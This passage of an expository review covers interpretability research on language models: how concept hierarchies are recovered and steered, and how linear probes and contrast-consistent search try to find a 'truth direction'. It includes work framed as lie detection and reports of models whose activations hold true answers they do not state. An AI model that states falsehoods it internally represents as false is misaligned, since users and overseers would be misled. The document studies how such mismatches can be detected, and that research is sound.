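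Steering counts as successful if the new parent becomes more likely than the old one, even if it isn't the top answer. In a related test across the four models, the new parent became the top answer in only 31% to 38% of cases. The scores above come from multiple-choice prompts, and much of the difference between the two methods depends on the prompt. With simple prompts of the form "X is a Y", steering in Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in about 80% of cases with LHE, while the success rate with the plain average of the children rose from 16% to 55%.

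Recovery can also succeed where steering mostly fails. In Qwen3 14B, LHE recovered the parents of 80% of organisms but steered only 12%. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering in layers 1 to 10 alone succeeded 40% of the time, against 4% in layers 12 to 21. By those later layers, the needed information may already have moved from the name to later positions in the text.

Sakata and colleagues also found that recovery and steering worked best with about 150 to 250 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. A single map for all five domains still recovered 66% of parents but steered only 36%, and a map from one domain often failed to steer in another. The directions that affect the output therefore depend on the domain.

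Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the domains share an internal arrangement. They described each domain's concept vectors by the distances at which points merge into groups or form loops. The average difference between two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and a baseline of random vectors or ordinary nouns. But the concept vectors all went through averaging and a low-rank map, whereas the nouns' activations came directly from one layer. This processing could make the domains look alike, so made-up hierarchies processed the same way would be a fairer baseline.

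### Does an edit fit the rest of the hierarchy?

Steering a model to place Tokyo in France changes one answer, which is not enough to show that the model connects cities, countries and continents. If it connects them, the same edit should also make it place Tokyo in Western Europe and in Europe, while an edit that changes Tokyo's country from Japan to China should leave its region as Eastern Asia and its continent as Asia.

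Sakata and colleagues tested this by editing only the direct parent and then asking about each level separately. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the result that the edited hierarchy implies.

| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 0.42 changed | 0.85 kept | 0.85 kept |
| In another region of the same continent | 0.32 changed | 0.55 changed | 0.85 kept |
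| On another continent | 0.30 changed | 0.56 changed | 0.63 changed |

Changed answers are better evidence than kept ones, because an edit that does nothing also keeps an answer. Across all models and domains, 59% to 100% of the answers that were meant to stay the same were right with no edit. When the new country was on another continent, LHE changed the continent 63% of the time, compared with 37% for the SVM's directions and 35% for the average of the children. In one successful case, an edit that changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco also changed its region from Western Asia to Northern Africa and its continent from Asia to Africa.

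But the changes don't seem to pass from the country up to the continent. In the last row, the continent changed in 63% of cases and the country in only 30%, so for at least a third of these places the model gave the new continent but not the new country. The gap was larger for people, although that test included only 28. Their broad group changed in 71% of cases and their specific occupation in 4%, so the model could classify someone as a scientist and still give their occupation as footballer.

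Shared components in the vectors of African countries would explain this pattern. Subtracting Israel's vector and adding Morocco's would then move an activation towards Africa in general, even when it falls short of Morocco. That fits the similarity of sibling categories in the last layer, but it could also happen in a model that represents only how similar places are. Repeating the edit with the average vector of Morocco's neighbours would help test this. If the continent changed just as often, the result would be evidence for regional similarity rather than a hierarchy of categories. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that an edit changes the whole hierarchy for an individual item.

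### Categories as combinations of attributes

The lattice hypothesis that Xiong proposes starts from attributes instead of parents. With a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m for each attribute m, the category with the set of attributes Y is an overlap of half-spaces:

R(Y) = {v : v · d_m ≥ τ_m for every m in Y}

The table shows which of three attributes each of four animals has. If the attributes' directions are perpendicular and their thresholds are 0, replacing "yes" with 1 and "no" with −1 gives each animal's coordinates.

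| | Flies | Gives milk | Lives in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | yes | no | no |
| Bat | yes | yes | no |
| Dolphin | no | yes | yes |
| Trout | no | no | yes |

A formal concept is a set of animals together with all the attributes they share, provided that no other animal has all of those attributes. This table has seven:

| Attributes | Animals |
|---|---|
| none | robin, bat, dolphin, trout |
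| flies | robin, bat |
| gives milk | bat, dolphin |
| lives in water | dolphin, trout |
| flies, gives milk | bat |
| gives milk, lives in water | dolphin |
| all three | none |

No animal in the table both flies and lives in water, so that combination is not a separate concept and merges with the empty one at the bottom. The meet of two concepts is the most general concept below both, found by combining their attributes. For example, the meet of "flies" and "gives milk" contains only the bat. The join of two concepts is the most specific concept above both, found by keeping only the attributes they share. The join of "bat" and "dolphin" is "gives milk", whose region is larger than the bat and dolphin regions together and would also include a cow.

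The result depends on which attributes the table includes. Here, the most specific concept that contains the robin is "flies", which also contains the bat, so bats are wrongly classified as a kind of robin. Adding the attribute "has feathers" would correct this error.

Xiong's directions recovered attributes better than random ones across all five WordNet domains and all three main models, not just for animals in Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 scores were 70% to 83%, compared with 45% to 50% for random directions and 50% to 68% for class means. Scores were lower for events and kinds of cognition than for animals, plants and foods. The attribute method was better than class means at predicting which concepts are nested under which in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was plants in Mistral-7B, where it scored 57.1% and class means scored 60.5%.

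The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. Xiong sampled pairs of concepts with a common descendant and found that the method ranked the correct meets and joins higher than both baselines did. But in a strict tree, two categories have a common descendant only if one contains the other, and their meet is then the narrower of the two. The published examples also include a supposed meet of "horse" and "zebra" that consists of ponies, stallions and mares, which are horses but not zebras. The scoring formula may be part of the problem. For each attribute, it gives a meet the smaller of the two concepts' values and a join the larger. By the definitions above, these should be reversed, since a meet has every attribute of both concepts.

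### Items with two parents

The bat in the table belongs under both "flies" and "gives milk", based on its attributes alone. Category vectors can represent this case too. Suppose "robin", "dog" and "bat" have perpendicular vectors r, d and t of length 1, and all other words are at the origin. Then (r + t)/2 is an exact category vector for flying animals, (d + t)/2 is one for mammals, and t is one for bats. The steps from the two parents to "bat" are (t − r)/2 and (t − d)/2, and each is perpendicular to its parent's vector.

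The accounts differ in where the double membership comes from. With category vectors, someone has to put "bat" on both word lists. In the lattice, its membership in both categories follows from its attributes, and attributes also predict where a new animal belongs. The LHE experiments can't distinguish the two accounts, because their data allow only one parent per item. In WordNet, "dog" comes under both "canine" and "domestic animal", so a direct test would be to edit one of these parents and check whether the other remains.

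A word with two meanings poses a different problem. A bat is both a mammal and a flying animal, but in most sentences the word "bat" means either the animal or the sports equipment. Hidden activations should differ between these two meanings, because they depend on context. The experiments on nested categories hardly test this, because Orhan and colleagues removed most ambiguous nouns and Xiong took final-layer activations for names without a surrounding sentence.

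## Finding a direction that separates true from false statements

Truth is a property of a whole statement, unlike a category such as "mammal", which applies to a thing. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada", neither "Chicago" nor "Canada" is false, so a model can represent the falsehood only after combining the two. Linear probes can separate true from false statements of this simple kind almost perfectly. It is harder to show that the probes detect truth rather than something correlated with it, such as how probable the text is.

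### Truth as factuality

Marks and Tegmark define truth as factual correctness, so "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false regardless of how a model processes it.

The truth of a statement differs from what a model writes. A model told to answer incorrectly may write "Paris is in Egypt", which is still false. Truth also differs from how the model would answer a question. "What country is Paris in? France" contains a correct answer but no statement, so Marks and Tegmark give it no truth value. A model might also answer a question wrongly even though its activations separate true statements on the subject from false ones. Finally, the most likely text isn't always true. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false.

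People supply the labels, so a probe learns from what people take to be true. Marks and Tegmark use only simple, uncontroversial statements, for which the truth matches what most educated people believe, so no experiment on these statements can distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects what those people believe.

### An early classifier

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early truth classifier in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They wrote 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, most of them from tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing the 1 with the number from another element's row. The classifier, a small neural network, took the model's activation at the end of each sentence as input. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the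 sixth.

In the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% with sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller model. Prompting OPT-6.7b directly with a few labelled examples also gave 54%. Testing on held-out topics makes these results more convincing, because memorising facts about cities would not help a classifier judge statements about chemical elements.

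The classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. Its accuracy was at most 64%, rising to 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to choose a better cut-off. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) also found that a classifier trained on the original sentences transferred poorly to facts generated by a model, and that a better cut-off helped little. Later work found that the classifier also failed on negated statements. Because the classifier is non-linear, its successes do not show that truth lies along a direction.

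### Why researchers use contrast pairs

Two arbitrary sentences differ in topic, wording and length, and a classifier can use any of these that correlates with the label. A contrast pair removes most of these differences. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" have the same topic, form and length.

Suppose an activation is the sum of a part for the question, a part for the final word, and t if the text is true or −t if it is false. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation gives

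h⁺ − h⁻ = (part for "Yes" − part for "No") ± 2t

This subtraction removes the question's contribution. The difference between the two final words is the same in every pair, so one can estimate it by averaging over the pairs and subtract it too, which leaves the part that depends on truth. The cancellation is only approximate in a real model, because the question can affect how the model processes the word "Yes".

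Making a statement false by replacing its country, rather than an answer, introduces a word that varies from pair to pair. If false statements ended in "China" more often than true ones, a probe could detect "China" instead of falsehood. Marks and Tegmark therefore draw the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones.

### Contrast-consistent search

With contrast pairs, it is possible to look for a truth direction without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The steps are:

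1. Complete each question q with "Yes" and with "No". Record the activation at the last token of each text, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).
2. Subtract the mean of all "Yes" activations from each φ(x⁺), and the mean of all "No" activations from each φ(x⁻).
3. Turn each result φ̃ into a probability that the text is true, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·φ̃ + b)). Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻.
4. Search for the θ and b that minimise the average over all pairs of L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
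5. To answer a new question, compute ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] and choose "Yes" if it is above 0.5.

The first term of the loss measures consistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, because one of them should be close to 0. Both terms are necessary, as these examples show:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
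| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The loss needs both terms because a probe that always gives 0.5 would minimize the consistency term, and one that always gives 0 would minimize the confidence term. The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so CCS finds an axis without showing which end is true. Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This uses labels, but only to make one yes-or-no choice for each test set.

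A made-up example with two coordinates shows what the second step does. The first coordinate is 3 after "Yes" and −3 after "No", and the second is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. "Are cats mammals?" then gives (3, 1) with "Yes" and (−3, −1) with "No", while "Are trout mammals?" gives (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The "Yes" mean is (3, 0) and the "No" mean is (−3, 0). Subtracting these means leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the cat question and (0, −1) and (0, 1) for the trout question, so only the truth coordinate still varies. With θ = (0, 2.2) and b = 0, the cat question gets p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, so the answer is "Yes". The two values are swapped for the trout question, so the answer is "No".

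Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards one label. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. These tasks cover more than factuality, because the correct answer is often the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article.

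In one test, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%, when applied to activations from the part of the model that processes the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when applied to the part that produces the output. The activations that process the input therefore seem to contain correct answers that the model doesn't give. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's answers, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the model imitating the errors.

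### Other features fit the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features other than truth are consistent in this way, contrary to what the argument for CCS assumes. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. In the animal example, the probe has the lowest possible loss but answers "Yes" to exactly the questions that mention an animal.

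The property is the same for both texts in a pair, but its combination with the answer changes, so a linear probe can use the property only if the activations contain that combination. The proof does not show that they do, so Farquhar and colleagues tested it with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each pair contained the same review, labelled positive in one text and negative in the other. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to 50%. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word instead.

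Farquhar and colleagues saw the same thing with a more natural distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, which was positive or negative at random. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. However, the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the earlier one, rather than anyone's opinion.

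The effect was weaker when Alice's view was only implied. In the prompt for a task about the topics of texts, Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly stayed accurate.

Adding a third coordinate to the example above shows why the method can find a distracting feature instead of truth. This coordinate is 3 if the answer matches Alice's and −3 if it does not. Alice says "Yes" to half of the questions and is right half of the time, so subtracting the means leaves the coordinate unchanged. A weight of 2.2 on truth gives a loss of 0.01. The same weight on agreement with Alice gives probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and a loss of about 0.000002. For weights of a given size, the loss is lowest for whichever flipping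 feature varies most.

The consistency condition also seems to contribute little. Burns and colleagues reached 70.1% accuracy without it, by taking the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the means removes the most prominent difference within pairs but doesn't guarantee that the next one is knowledge. CCS works on ordinary datasets because the correct answer is often the most prominent difference left after the subtraction. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the correct answers were still readable from the activations, but a probe needs labels to determine which feature it reads.

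### The datasets of Marks and Tegmark

*The Geometry of Truth* therefore relies mainly on labelled statements, and combines probes with interventions. Marks and Tegmark wrote most of the statements from templates:

- "The city of [city] is in [country]", and the same with "is not in".
- "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and the same with "does not mean".
- "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", for numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine.
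- Two city statements joined by "and" or by "or".

The statements within each dataset differ little except in whether they are true. In the "and" dataset, each of the two joined statements is true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently of the other, so half of the combined statements are true. Marks and Tegmark also used three collections from earlier work, in which the claims are more varied and some are ambiguous.

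### Where the signal is

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching on three LLaMA-2 models to find out which activations to probe. The prompt gave two statements about cities, each labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how much each copy raised the log probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE".

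Copying activations from one run into the other had a large effect in three places. The first was the city's name, where the activation probably identifies the city. The second was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. The third was the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer. The full stop is the same in both runs, so the activation there must carry information from earlier words. Marks and Tegmark took this information to be whether the statement is true, and probed it in the rest of the study. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, this pattern appeared for cities but not for Spanish words.

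### Plots and transfer

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Marks and Tegmark applied it to the activations at the full stop, this time without any prompt about truth. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements formed separate groups along the first two components. The analysis doesn't use the true and false labels, so overfitting to them can't explain the separation. But almost nothing except truth varied within each dataset, so if the model represented truth, or something correlated with it, that was likely to be prominent.

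Comparing datasets is therefore more informative. The first component for cities also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including some varied ones. Other pairs of datasets did not match. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, true and false separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model and in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model grouped these statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

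Trained probes gave a similar result. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whichever method produced them. The two kinds of statement share almost no vocabulary, so the probes cannot have relied on particular words. Difference-of-means probes transferred about as well as logistic regression probes in these models, but worse in the 7-billion-parameter model.

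### Making a model treat false statements as true

To test whether a model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark gave it two labelled translations and then a new one to judge. They added a probe's direction θ to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They scaled θ so that adding it moved the probe's score for the average false training statement to that of the average true one.

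Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements. For false statements, the effect of the intervention is

(D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, an intervention that moves the false statements to 0.25 has an effect of 0.85. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The table shows some of the results.

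| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
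| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can thus reverse a model's judgement of Spanish translations. Directions that classify the translations about equally well differ greatly in how much they change that judgement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction learned from number comparisons classified over 95% of the translations correctly but moved the model's judgement of false ones only about a quarter of the way towards true.

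Marks and Tegmark conclude that the difference of means finds directions that affect the model's output more, but their scaling exaggerates this advantage. The difference-of-means method adds δ, the difference between the two class means. For a logistic regression direction at an angle α to δ, the scaling rule gives a vector of length ‖δ‖ cos α, which is shorter than δ unless the directions coincide. At 60°, it is half as long. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much of the gap is due to direction. The table also has no results for random vectors of the same length, so its best baseline is the last row.

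### Truth or probability?

True statements are usually more probable than false ones, so a truth probe might just measure how probable a text is. Azaria and Mitchell found that raw probability is a poor guide to truth, because it also depends on the text's length and on how common its words are. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times as high as "The world is round and rotates". Their classifier, which outputs values from 0 (false) to 1 (true), gave the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

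When templates remove most of the differences in length and wording between statements, probability and truth are closely correlated. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model gave each statement.

| Statements | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|
| Cities | +0.85 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | +0.95 |
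| Spanish translations, negated | −0.89 |

A probe that detected only how probable a statement is would seem to detect truth in affirmative statements, but it would mislabel most negated ones. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations did better on negated statements about translations than probes trained only on the affirmative city statements. Probability alone can't explain this improvement, because the true negated statements about translations are the less probable ones.

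Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on probability, using non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely one. These probes separated true from false statements accurately on some datasets, such as Spanish translations, but did worse than chance on others where truth and probability were negatively correlated. The truth probes must therefore detect something other than probability, although this could still be a feature that only correlates with truth on these sentences. The most serious alternative explanations involve negation.

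The control is weaker for the interventions, because the direction for likely text also changed the model's judgements, with an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13-billion-parameter model. All the interventions used affirmative translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so pushing towards "probable" and pushing towards "true" should have similar effects. The better directions from cities had stronger effects, but repeating the experiment on negated translations would more clearly separate the effect of truth from that of probability.

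### Replications

Marks and Tegmark obtained all of these results on LLaMA-2, released in 2023. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated one intervention on the 13-billion-parameter model to test *MURANO*, their software for such experiments. The effects were 0.88 for false statements and 0.98 for true ones, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. Probe accuracies matched less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points. The replication confirms the original calculation but doesn't test it on another model.

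Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested models from LLaMA-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. As a control, they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights. Probes for statements about animals then had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model. The probes therefore relied on what the model learned in training and could not separate true from false statements using the words alone. In the trained model, probes for single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success.

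Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, reused the city statements on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Gemma-2. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes separated true from false city statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Probes trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred to statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 in layer 25, much as probes trained on number comparisons had transferred to Spanish words. Separation was weaker when the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Even a probe trained on that task had an AUROC of only 0.82.

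*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that trained linear probes and differences of means could classify statements as true or false, most accurately in the middle layers. The studies by Bao et al. and Poulis et al. use models released in 2024 or earlier, all much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Both studies only read the activations, and neither repeats the interventions on a newer model.

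Interventions are needed because a direction that can be read from the activations may have no effect on the model's answers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined prompts that Minerva-7B answered falsely although its activations contained the true answer. Removing a linear probe's direction restored the true answer in none of 25 cases, while removing the direction of the false answer's token restored it in 11. Truth is also still difficult to detect in sentences that a model generates itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that hidden activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, and that some false answers come from nearly the same internal process as correct ones. A probe that works on "The city of Paris is in France" may therefore miss a false claim that the model produces from a strong association.

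## Negation and the rival explanations of truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on sentences that were almost all affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that a classifier trained this way usually does worse than guessing when the same kind of sentence contains "not".

They rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA-30B, which has 60 layers, using the activation from one of three late layers at the last word of each sentence. They trained it on six topics and tested it on a seventh, which was either scientific facts or companies. They then tested it on negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Finally, they retrained it with the affirmative statements on the test topic and negated statements on the other topic. The table gives the range of accuracies across the three layers.

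| Test topic | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A classifier that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated fact whenever it was wrong about the affirmative one, which is about 18% of the time. The actual scores lie between 18% and 50%, so "not" affected the classifier's output, but too little. The extra training helped less than one might expect. For scientific facts, it added only 550 negated sentences to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so the classifier could fit its training data well and still get most negations wrong.

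### What would count as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training data would not solve the whole problem. People can label only statements whose truth is clear, and most of those statements are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that detected any of these properties would score about as well as one that detected truth. Adding negated statements rules out the property "true and contains no negation". Ruling out common belief is harder, because it requires statements that most people get wrong but whose answers the researchers are sure of.

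Even an accurate probe might not show what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who predicts stock prices by reversing the forecasts of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them, since he buys stocks according to his own forecasts. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions that Harding proposed for representations in neural networks in general. A pattern of activations must carry information about truth, the model must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent, for example by marking a false statement as true.

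A probe's accuracy is evidence only that the activations contain the information, while Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence that the model uses it. Simple facts hardly test misrepresentation, because a capable model gets few of them wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann think that keeping track of the truth could help a model predict text and that whether models do so is an empirical question, so they do not conclude that models lack beliefs.

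### A direction for truth and a direction for polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negations with two directions instead of one. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation at the end of a statement is then approximately

a = μ + tG + tpP

Here μ is the mean activation for the statement's topic and polarity. G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true for every statement. P is the polarity direction, along which true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated.

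| Statement | t | p | tp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Egypt | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Egypt | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 when the statement mentions France and −1 when it mentions Egypt. We can therefore interpret P as the direction for whether the city is in the country, regardless of what the sentence claims.

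Bürger and colleagues estimate G and P by least squares, using equal numbers of statements from each topic. For one topic with balanced labels, the estimates depend only on two differences. Let d_A be the mean activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and let d_N be the same difference for negated statements. Then d_A = 2(G + P) and d_N = 2(G − P), so G = (d_A + d_N)/4 and P = (d_A − d_N)/4. Any two differences can be written this way, so a good fit on one topic is no evidence for the account. It can be tested only by checking whether the same G and P also fit other topics.

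In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues estimated the general truth direction, G, from five of six topics at a time. It accurately classified both affirmative and negated statements on the omitted topic. The polarity-sensitive direction, P, was accurate on affirmative statements but had an accuracy near zero on negated ones. The researchers also compared the average activations for true and false statements within each topic. One direction accounted for about 60% of the variance in these differences for affirmative statements, and two accounted for over 60% when negated statements were included. If the differences were unrelated across topics and equal in size, both figures would be about 17%.

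After removing the directions G and P, Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a direction learned from what was left did not transfer to other topics. Each topic therefore seems to have its own features that happen to correlate with truth.

The equation also implies that contrast-consistent search (CCS) should find G when given pairs of a statement and its negation. Both t and p change sign between the two, so tp stays the same. Subtracting one activation from the other therefore cancels P and leaves 2tG and a constant. CCS reached 82% accuracy on unseen topics in LLaMA3-8B. In LLaMA-30B, Levinstein and Herrmann got only 50% to 57%, because most of their probes had learned to detect the negation. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted each group's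 mean, which prevents any linear probe from completely separating the two groups on its training data. But these probes had a hidden layer, so they could use other differences between the groups.

### When a probe works, fails or reverses

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along G + P. To find its score for any statement, subtract μ and take the dot product with G + P. If G and P are at right angles, and |G| and |P| are their lengths, the scores are

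affirmative: t(G + P) · (G + P) = t(|G|² + |P|²)

negated: t(G − P) · (G + P) = t(|G|² − |P|²)

Whether the probe works on negated statements depends only on which of the two vectors is longer. (The formula for negated statements holds at any angle between G and P.)

| Length of G | Length of P | Score of a true affirmative statement | Score of a true negated statement | Result on negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
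| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | Reversed |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | No signal |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Works |

False statements have the same scores with the opposite sign. If the activations vary little in other ways, the probe's AUROC on negated statements is about 0 in the first row, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third. Its AUROC on affirmative statements is about 1 in every row, so testing it only on those would not reveal a failure on negated ones.

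In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured a clear reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. In layer 14, a direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.95 on the negated statements, so the activations did encode whether those statements were true. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. This implies that P is about 1.6 times as long as G, if the two are at right angles.

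### From layer to layer

The relative lengths of G and P change as a model processes a statement, which explains most of what Poulis and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Their probes for affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on those statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated city statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10 but worked well from the middle layers on.

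Poulis and colleagues also measured the share of truth-related variance along each direction, which is roughly proportional to the direction's squared length. In layer 7 the share was about 0.38 for P and 0.1 for G, so P was about twice as long as G, as in the first row of the table. In layer 12 both shares were about 0.33, so the lengths were about equal, as in the second row. By layer 16, G had the larger share and P was shrinking. Bürger and colleagues also chose layer 12, in a closely related model, and found that true and false negated statements did not separate along the affirmative direction, as expected if P and G are equally long.

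Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false were opposite for city statements and their negations in early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure appears at one stage of the computation and is not a universal property of how models represent truth. The equation can still hold in later layers, but P is short there, so one direction is enough for these statements.

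The choice of layers does not explain the original failure, however. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA-30B, where a probe trained on affirmative statements should have transferred to negated ones. They read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, but this made little difference in their initial tests. Their older model or more varied statements could be the reason.

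### Harder statements and added instructions

The equation assumes that the model has worked out whether the statement is true. For statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic, Poulis and colleagues found that the signals were much weaker and appeared in later layers. Probes separated true from false almost perfectly for "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" followed by two names, which only requires checking that both cities are in France. Accuracy dropped when the list had three names and changed little as lists grew longer. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. In arithmetic, even probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

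This could mean that the models compute the answer without storing it along a line, or that they often get the answer wrong. Poulis and colleagues did not check how well the models answer these questions, so we can't tell which. The harder statements are also longer.

Instructions also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple city statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction became almost orthogonal to the one for the bare statement. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. With the instruction, probes trained on one-step sums transferred to city statements with an average AUROC of 1.0, up from 0.96, and probes trained on two-step sums reached 0.96. An equally long prefix of random words changed the direction less and did not improve transfer in this way.

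The end of the prompt seems to matter most. When the prompt included the question but not "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for the bare statement. At "Answer:" the model is about to reply, so a probe there may detect the upcoming "yes" or "no". That would explain why different instructions give similar directions and why transfer between unrelated subjects improves.

### One direction in fifteen models

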